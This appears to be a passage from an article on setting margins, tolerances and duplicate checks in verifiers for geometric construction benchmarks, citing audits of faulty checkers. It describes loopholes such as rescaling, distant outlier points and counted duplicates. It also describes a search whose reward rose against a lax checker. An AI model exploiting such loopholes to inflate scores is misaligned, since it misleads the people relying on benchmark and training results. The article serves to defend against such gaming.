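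In high dimensions, the largest possible minimum separation falls very slowly as points are added. In dimension 11, the catalogue's largest cosine for 84 points corresponds to a separation of about 1.21, and the one for 740 points to about 0.94. On a sphere in three dimensions, nine times as many points would cut the separation to about a third.

Conversely, a small change in the margin makes a large difference to the number of points. By the volume comparison, reducing the margin by 1 per cent in dimension 11 makes room for about 10 per cent more points. Kravatskiy and colleagues point out that the largest cosines of the best configurations they knew for 593 and 596 points differ by 0.18 per cent, so the minimum distances differ by about 0.09 per cent. The 604-sphere configuration has made that comparison obsolete, but the comparison still shows why nobody should round the margin in a kissing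 problem.

### What random points do

A required separation far below the largest possible one can still reject ordinary lists of points. If n points are placed at random in the unit square, they form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair is closer than r with probability about πr², so the expected number of such close pairs is about λ = πn²r²/2. *Poisson approximation with applications to stochastic geometry* (2021) proves bounds on the error in approximating the probability of no close pairs by e^(−λ). Setting e^(−λ) to one half gives a median smallest distance of about 0.66/n. The largest possible separation is much greater, about 1.07/√n for large n.

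A margin of 0.01/√n looks lenient because it shrinks in step with the ceiling and stays below 1 per cent of it. The last column of the table gives the share of random lists that would pass.

| Points | Ceiling from Oler's inequality | Median smallest distance, random points | Random lists that pass a margin of 0.01/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.00066 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.000066 | 21% |
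| 100,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0000066 | Almost none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 0.00000066 | Almost none |

With a margin of 0.1/n, λ is about 0.016 for every n, so about 98 per cent of random lists pass. How fast the margin should shrink as n grows therefore depends on which answers the problem should admit. It can shrink like 1/√n if good answers are evenly spaced, but it has to shrink like 1/n if they may contain random or irregular parts.

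Random points on spheres also tend to have a much smaller minimum separation than the best arrangement. *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (Brauchart, Reznikov and colleagues, 2015) starts with the circle, where n evenly spaced points are 2π/n apart but the smallest gap between n random points averages 2π/n². It proves that on a k-dimensional sphere, the smallest distance between random points averages on the order of n^(−2/k), compared with n^(−1/k) for the best arrangement. For an ordinary sphere (k = 2), one of the paper's bounds implies that at least 99 per cent of random lists of n points meet a required separation of 0.28/n, whatever n is.

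Point sets can be much better separated than random points without being optimal. Hardin, Michaels and Saff (2016), in *A Comparison of Popular Point Configurations on $\mathbb{S}^2$*, call a family of point sets on the ordinary sphere well-separated if the smallest distance is at least some constant divided by √n. They prove that points placed at regular intervals along a spiral from pole to pole have a smallest distance of about 3.13/√n for large n, which is 82 per cent of Fejes Tóth's bound. Such a spiral can be generated for any n in a few lines of code, so it is a convenient test of a proposed margin.

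Hammersley points, which come from reversing the binary digits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, spread evenly over the sphere in the sense that every region gets its proper share as n grows. But Hardin and colleagues note in their survey that these points are not well-separated. If a problem requires only even coverage, any margin of the form c/√n will wrongly reject them once n is large enough.

Random points are much less likely to fall close together in high dimensions. For 593 random directions in dimension 11, the formula of Brauchart and colleagues gives a smallest angle of roughly 20 degrees. Their bound also shows that at most about two in a million such lists contain two directions within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of each other. A required separation of 0.1 radians would therefore reject almost no random lists, while still excluding points that a search has pushed closer together than that.

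### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin, such as 0.001, has a clear meaning when the problem fixes a length. For example, the unit square has side 1, the centres in a kissing configuration lie at distance 2 from the origin, and unit-distance problems fix a distance of 1. A submitter cannot enlarge these configurations without breaking another condition.

Many other problems do not change under rescaling. Whether a set of points contains a convex heptagon, for instance, does not depend on the unit of length. Suppose a verifier for such a problem requires all points to be 0.001 apart, and a list contains two points only 10⁻⁹ apart. The submitter can multiply every coordinate by 10⁷, which leaves all the polygons intact and puts those two points 0.01 apart. The margin then excludes nothing except points that the arithmetic cannot tell apart. Near 10¹³, neighbouring doubles are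 about 0.002 apart, so any two coordinates that differ at all differ by more than the margin. (This is a loophole derived by reasoning.)

The remedy is to divide the smallest distance by the list's diameter (its largest distance) and apply the margin to that ratio. Geometers use the inverse of this ratio, called the spread. *Finding Points in Convex Position in Density-Restricted Sets* (2022) calls a set of n points in d dimensions dense if its spread is at most a constant times n^(1/d). The volume comparison shows that every set's spread is at least some smaller constant times n^(1/d), so a dense set's relative separation is within a constant factor of the largest possible.

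Even a relative margin can change the answer to a problem. Erdős and Szekeres constructed sets of 2^(k−2) points in the plane that contain no convex polygon with k corners. For k = 22, such a set has about a million points, but its spread is very large. Pavel Valtr proved that if n points in the plane are dense, meaning that their minimum separation is at least of order 1/√n relative to the diameter, and no three lie on a line, then they contain a convex polygon with at least a constant times n^(1/3) corners. For a million points, n^(1/3) is 100. Requiring this margin therefore changes the growth of the guaranteed number of corners from logarithmic in n to order n^(1/3).

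The same relative margin, of order 1/√n, does not change the answer to a closely related question if the constant is small enough. Horton found arbitrarily large sets with no empty convex heptagon, meaning one with no other point of the set inside it. His sets also have a very large spread, so the margin would reject them. However, *Finding Points in Convex Position in Density-Restricted Sets* recounts that Valtr showed that dense sets with the same property exist.

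Dividing by the diameter also has a weakness, because one distant point can greatly increase the diameter. Suppose 999 points in the unit square are at least 0.01 apart, and we add one point a million units away. The relative separation falls from at least 0.007 to about 10⁻⁸. A verifier with a relative margin of 10⁻⁶ then rejects the list, although no two points have moved closer together.

A distant point can only make a relative margin stricter, but it can help a submitter exploit a relative tolerance in the verifier. Suppose a program looks for 100 points with as few distinct distances as possible, divides every distance by the diameter, and rounds the results to nine decimal places. A submitter puts 99 points anywhere in a disc of diameter 1 and the last point 10¹⁰ away. All the distances among the 99 points round to 0 and all those to the distant point round to 1, so the program counts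 only two distinct distances. (This loophole is derived by reasoning.) A relative margin of 10⁻⁶ closes the loophole because it is well above the relative rounding error.

Measuring the separation against the diameter is safer than measuring it against a typical spacing, such as the median distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, unless the problem has good constructions with distant points. A typical spacing can avoid the trouble with distant points, but it is easier to cheat. If a list consists of 50 pairs, each with its two points 10⁻⁹ apart, the smallest distance and the median nearest-neighbour distance are both 10⁻⁹, so their ratio is 1, the same as for a perfect grid.

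### A relative tolerance that accepted wrong answers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) shows how a relative rule can fail at one end of its range. Xin's audit tested four programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer. AI developers use such programs to score benchmarks and to decide when a language model earns a reward in training. Xin's test program altered known answers in ways that either preserved or changed their meaning, so the right verdict was known in advance.

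One of the four programs compares the answers first as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and then symbolically. This program returned a verdict on 1,287 changed answers that differed from the correct value by exactly one. It rejected all 1,081 with a correct value below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a correct value of 10,000 or more. The other three programs rejected every off-by-one answer.

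The threshold follows from the tolerance, since an error of 1 in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴. It cannot be read from the overall error rate of 16 per cent, which depends on how many large answers the test set contains. Xin did not train a model with the faulty program, so the audit documents an error in a verifier, not an AI system exploiting one.

The same rule would not work for checking records in high-dimensional kissing problems. The recent improvement in dimension 25 added one sphere, a relative change of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would treat the old and new records as equal.

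Duplicate checks can contain this error too. NumPy's `isclose` has a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ plus a small absolute tolerance, so it treats 100,000 and 100,001 as equal. A verifier that used it to find repeated points would reject a correct list containing (100000, 0) and (100001, 0). A program should compare whole numbers exactly.

### Choosing the number

A workable procedure has five steps:

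1. Compute the floor from the size of the coordinates, the distance formula and the tolerances in the verifier's other tests.
2. Compute the ceiling from the number of points and the region where they must lie.
3. Choose a margin between the two and check that known good constructions pass, including irregular ones.
4. State the margin in the problem, along with the length it is measured against.
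5. Halve the margin and see whether the best results change.

For 1,000 points in the unit square and a verifier that accepts distances within 10⁻⁹ of 1, the floor is about 0.00009 and the ceiling about 0.035. A margin of 0.0001 is a reasonable choice because it is just above the floor and about 98 per cent of random lists pass it.

The same settings don't work with 10,000 points, because passing 98 per cent of random lists would require a margin of about 0.00001, which is below the floor. Raising the margin to the floor would reject about 70 per cent of the lists. It is better to reduce the tolerance to 10⁻¹¹, which lowers the floor to about 0.000009.

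Stating the margin in the problem matters because it can change which answers are valid. If the verifier applies an unstated margin, a submitter whose answer is correct for the problem as written cannot tell why it failed, and two people reporting results for the same problem may have solved different versions of it.

Halving the margin shows whether it is only a safeguard or also affects the best score. In the Heilbronn problem for 11 points in a triangle of side 1, any configuration that matches the record has its points at least 0.0316 apart, so reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.005 doesn't change the record. When four points in the interval from 0 to 1 have to maximise the sum of their distances, the same reduction raises the best total from 3.98 to 3.99. Some of the points end up as close together as the margin allows, and the score mostly reflects the choice of margin. The effect can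 be much larger when a 100 × 100 grid is rescaled to produce unit distances, as in the last section. Halving the margin from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the maximum number of unit distances from 72,144 to 94,280, which the grid reaches when it is scaled so that a squared distance of 325 becomes 1.

A second search is not always necessary. If the smallest distance in the best answer equals the margin to several digits, the margin is probably limiting the score. That is fine if the problem itself requires a minimum distance, as in the antenna example. Otherwise the margin is too large, or the verifier should use an exact test instead.

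A margin can pass the halving test and still fail to exclude the trivial solutions it was meant to exclude. In the earlier problem of finding 12 points on a sphere that form a 3-design, the trivial solution is an octahedron combined with a rotated copy of itself. A margin of 0.1 passes the test because the icosahedron is a valid answer with a separation of 1.051, so halving the margin changes nothing. However, this margin excludes only copies that are rotated slightly. Turning the copy by 60 degrees about the line through the centres of two opposite faces gives 12 points that are all at least 0.816 apart. To exclude this, the margin would have to be more than three-quarters of the largest possible separation. Since a 3-design on the ordinary sphere needs at least six points, it is simpler to test whether any six of the 12 already form one, which takes only 924 checks.

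## Writing the rule and testing the verifier

A task should state any margin, whether the answer is a set or a multiset, when two entries count as equal, what arithmetic the verifier uses and what happens to duplicates. The wordings below do this for a binary code, a kissing configuration and a unit-distance set.

### Wording for three tasks

For a binary code of length 24 and minimum distance 4:

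> A submission is a list of binary words of length 24, treated as a set. Two words are equal if they agree in all 24 places. The verifier removes repeated words, then checks that every two remaining words differ in at least four places. It compares words exactly, with no tolerance or extra margin. The score is the number of remaining words.

For a kissing configuration in dimension 11:

> A submission is a list of nonzero vectors with 11 coordinates. Each coordinate is a pair of integers (a, b) between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, which stands for a + b√2. Only direction matters, so two vectors are equal if one is a positive multiple of the other. The verifier rejects any list with equal vectors. Vectors at different positions in the list must be at least 60 degrees apart, and exactly 60 degrees is allowed. The verifier tests this with exact arithmetic and no tolerance. The score is the number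 of vectors.

The format includes √2 because the 604-sphere configuration has irrational cosines, so a rule that allowed only integers would exclude the record. Multiplying that configuration by 3 removes its fractions so that it fits the format. The angle test still needs only integer arithmetic, because it checks the sign of p + q√2, which a program can find by comparing p² with 2q². Zhang similarly allows coordinates of the form a + b√3 in dimension 13, so that submitters can enter the 1,154-sphere record.

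For a unit-distance set of 300 points:

> A submission consists of 300 points and a positive integer m. Each point is a pair of integers, which count steps in two directions 60 degrees apart. If two points differ by a steps in one direction and b in the other, their squared distance is a² + ab + b². The points form a set, and two points are equal if both integers agree. The verifier rejects any list with repeated points or without exactly 300 entries. The score is the number of pairs whose squared distance is exactly m. There is no tolerance and no minimum separation.

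This task needs no margin because the coordinates and the distance test are exact. Some constructions don't fit the grid, so the task's scores are only lower bounds for the original problem.

The code task removes duplicates because a search can easily create them by accident. The other two tasks reject duplicates, one because it is for claimed records and the other because it fixes the number of points.

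### The order of the steps

All three verifiers can follow the same outline:

```
entries = parse(file)                   # without rounding
for x in entries:
    if malformed(x): reject             # wrong length, type or size; zero vector
points = [canonical(x) for x in entries]
if has_repeats(points): reject          # code: remove the repeats instead
n = len(points)
if not allowed(n): reject               # unit distances: n must be 300
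for every i < j:
    if not valid_pair(points[i], points[j]): reject
return n                                # unit distances: count pairs at distance m
```

After the verifier puts the entries in canonical form (for a direction, the vector divided by the absolute value of its first nonzero coordinate), every step uses `points` rather than `entries`, so the count and the distances refer to the same collection.

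If `has_repeats` missed a repeat, the final loop would still catch it for the code and the kissing configuration, but the unit-distance task has no second check for repeats.

Returning a reason with each rejection also helps. In *MathConstruct*, a benchmark of 121 construction tasks from mathematics competitions, every checking function returns a message explaining what is wrong with a rejected answer. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used these messages to review the checkers.

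### How benchmarks check their verifiers

The Endless Exam uses two separately written sets of mathematical checks. The second runs on every construction that the first accepts, and on one reference construction for each of the 69 tasks. Zhang reports that the two agreed on validity and score every time. The verifiers also rejected every deliberately invalid submission Zhang tested, including lists with duplicates, false size claims and invalid certificates. The tests for spherical codes included angles exactly at the limit. For small codes, the verifiers' decisions matched exhaustive checks.

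According to a sample prompt from the exam, an answer containing duplicates scores zero, but the program merges repeats that come from expanding an orbit.

The agreement between the two sets of checks is good evidence against false acceptances but weaker evidence against false rejections. The second set never runs on a model's answer that the first has rejected, so only the references could reveal a false rejection by the first. The two sets also share the code that reads answers and expands compact descriptions, so a mistake there could affect both.

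*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) applied a second, independent checker to rejected answers as well as accepted ones. The benchmark asks language models to prove or disprove 492 conjectures in Lean, and its first checker accepted solutions to 147 of them from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When the second checker examined all of that model's submissions, it did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements were defective, but it accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The total fell to 144.

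Each task in *MathConstruct* has a function that checks answers and another that produces valid ones. Both functions have unit tests, and at least one other team member reviewed each task. Even so, Balunović and colleagues later dropped five problems and corrected the checkers for five more.

Distinctness matters for 17 of their tasks, which come from problems that ask for a proof that infinitely many objects of some kind exist. A model can show that it knows such a family by producing k examples. The verifier then has to require k different examples, or one example listed k times would pass. Another 18 tasks come from problems that ask for all objects of some kind. If a verifier checked only that each entry was valid and that the list had the right length, it would accept a repeat in place of a missing object. (These are loopholes derived by reasoning, not reported faults in the benchmark.)

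*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 olympiad problems that require an explicit construction. A problem qualifies only if its verifier accepts a reference answer submitted in the same way as a model's. A language model helps audit whether the code still matches the original problem, and a person inspects how strict the verifier is. The reference answer can expose a false rejection, but it cannot expose a missing distinctness check because a correct set has no repeats. Finding a missing check requires the audit, the inspection or a deliberately bad input.

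HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, uses a different program to check each type of construction. A submission to an optimisation problem passes if it strictly improves on the best known result (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*). If the program counted duplicates, a published record with one point listed twice would pass, as in the hypothetical case of the 604 spheres. The benchmark's verification scripts are public, so outsiders can test whether they count duplicates.

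### Tests for distinctness

A small example with a known answer is enough to test most of the rules. In three dimensions, the twelve vectors with two coordinates equal to ±1 and one equal to 0 form a kissing configuration of the largest possible size, in which each outer sphere touches four others. A three-dimensional version of the kissing task should give the following results.

| Test | List | Correct result | Error it exposes |
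|---|---|---|---|
| Known optimum with touching spheres | The 12 vectors | Score of 12 | Requiring more than 60 degrees |
| Rescaled set | All 12 multiplied by 1,000,000 | Score of 12 | Overflow, or a tolerance that depends on scale |
| Exact copy | The 12 and a second (1, 1, 0) | Rejection | Skipping equal entries but counting them |
| Copy in another notation | The 12 and (2, 2, 0) | Rejection | Looking for duplicates before normalising |
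| Copy moved by less than the tolerance | The 12 and (1000000, 1000000, 1) | Rejection | Skipping near-coincident points but counting them |
| Reordered set | Each list above, shuffled | Same result as before | Comparing only neighbouring entries |

The moved copy is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ radians from (1, 1, 0), so a program that treats directions within 10⁻⁶ of each other as the same would skip that pair. A verifier that removes duplicates should return 12 for the exact copy and for the copy in another notation, but it should reject the moved copy, because that is a different direction and its angle to (1, 1, 0) is far too small.

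The angle test can hide a faulty duplicate check, so the unit-distance task needs its own test. The earlier example of a regular hexagon with its centre listed twice works if the required number of points is set to eight. The verifier should reject this list, not return 18. For the rescaling test, doubling every coordinate and multiplying m by 4 should leave the score unchanged.

A program can generate many more bad inputs by altering valid ones, a technique called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used it to test verifiers for simple arithmetic problems. One verifier took the first number in the response as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. Ray introduced the faults on purpose, so these figures do not measure how often verifiers in use go wrong.

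Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker, which accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 that Ray classed as wrong. Those ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they are wrong depends on whether the rule requires a marked answer. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify, but in this sample it still accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the others.

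Another program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty inputs in a separate test of structured commands, but only because it could not parse any of them. A verifier that rejects everything passes any test with only bad inputs, so the table also includes valid lists.

### False rejection and false acceptance

If tolerances, margins and formats are too loose, the verifier accepts wrong answers, and if they are too strict, it rejects correct ones.

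Strictness has already caused trouble in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems, each with its own verifier. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI removed two problems on 31 July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". One problem was to find a surface with many singularities (points where it is not smooth). The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that a single crossing change can untie it. Neither problem is about repeated points, but their removal shows that a verifier can be too unreliable to use even if nobody has exploited it.

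According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch reviews its verifiers' code and tests them on problem variants that have known solutions. A verifier can pass these tests and still reject a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar form. A month before the removals, Epoch had noted that the verifier for the surface problem could not yet handle an approach it called Method C. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the removals to argue that checks of constructed objects are prone to both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Their own benchmark requires Lean proofs instead.

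A format can also exclude correct answers. In the Endless Exam, the formats for trifference codes of length 64 allow at most 531,441 words, the size that Claude Opus 5.5 reached. A model that found a larger code could not submit it. Zhang describes 531,441 as a limit of the format, not a known optimum.

Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse depends on what happens after the verifier's decision. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it, so a false acceptance mainly wastes an expert's time. A false rejection is harder to notice, because people have little reason to recheck a rejected answer.

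False acceptances do more damage in an automated search or in training, because the score guides the next attempt before anyone has checked it. Ray ran a simple search that kept high-scoring responses and altered them. With the faulty arithmetic checker, the average reward reached 0.967 out of 1, but the strict checker accepted only about 15 per cent of the same responses.

For a search, it is therefore safer to use a strict verifier and keep the rejected lists that come close to a record, so that a slower, exact program can recheck them later. In the kissing task, the lists to keep would be those with at least 605 different directions in which every angle is above, say, 59.999 degrees.
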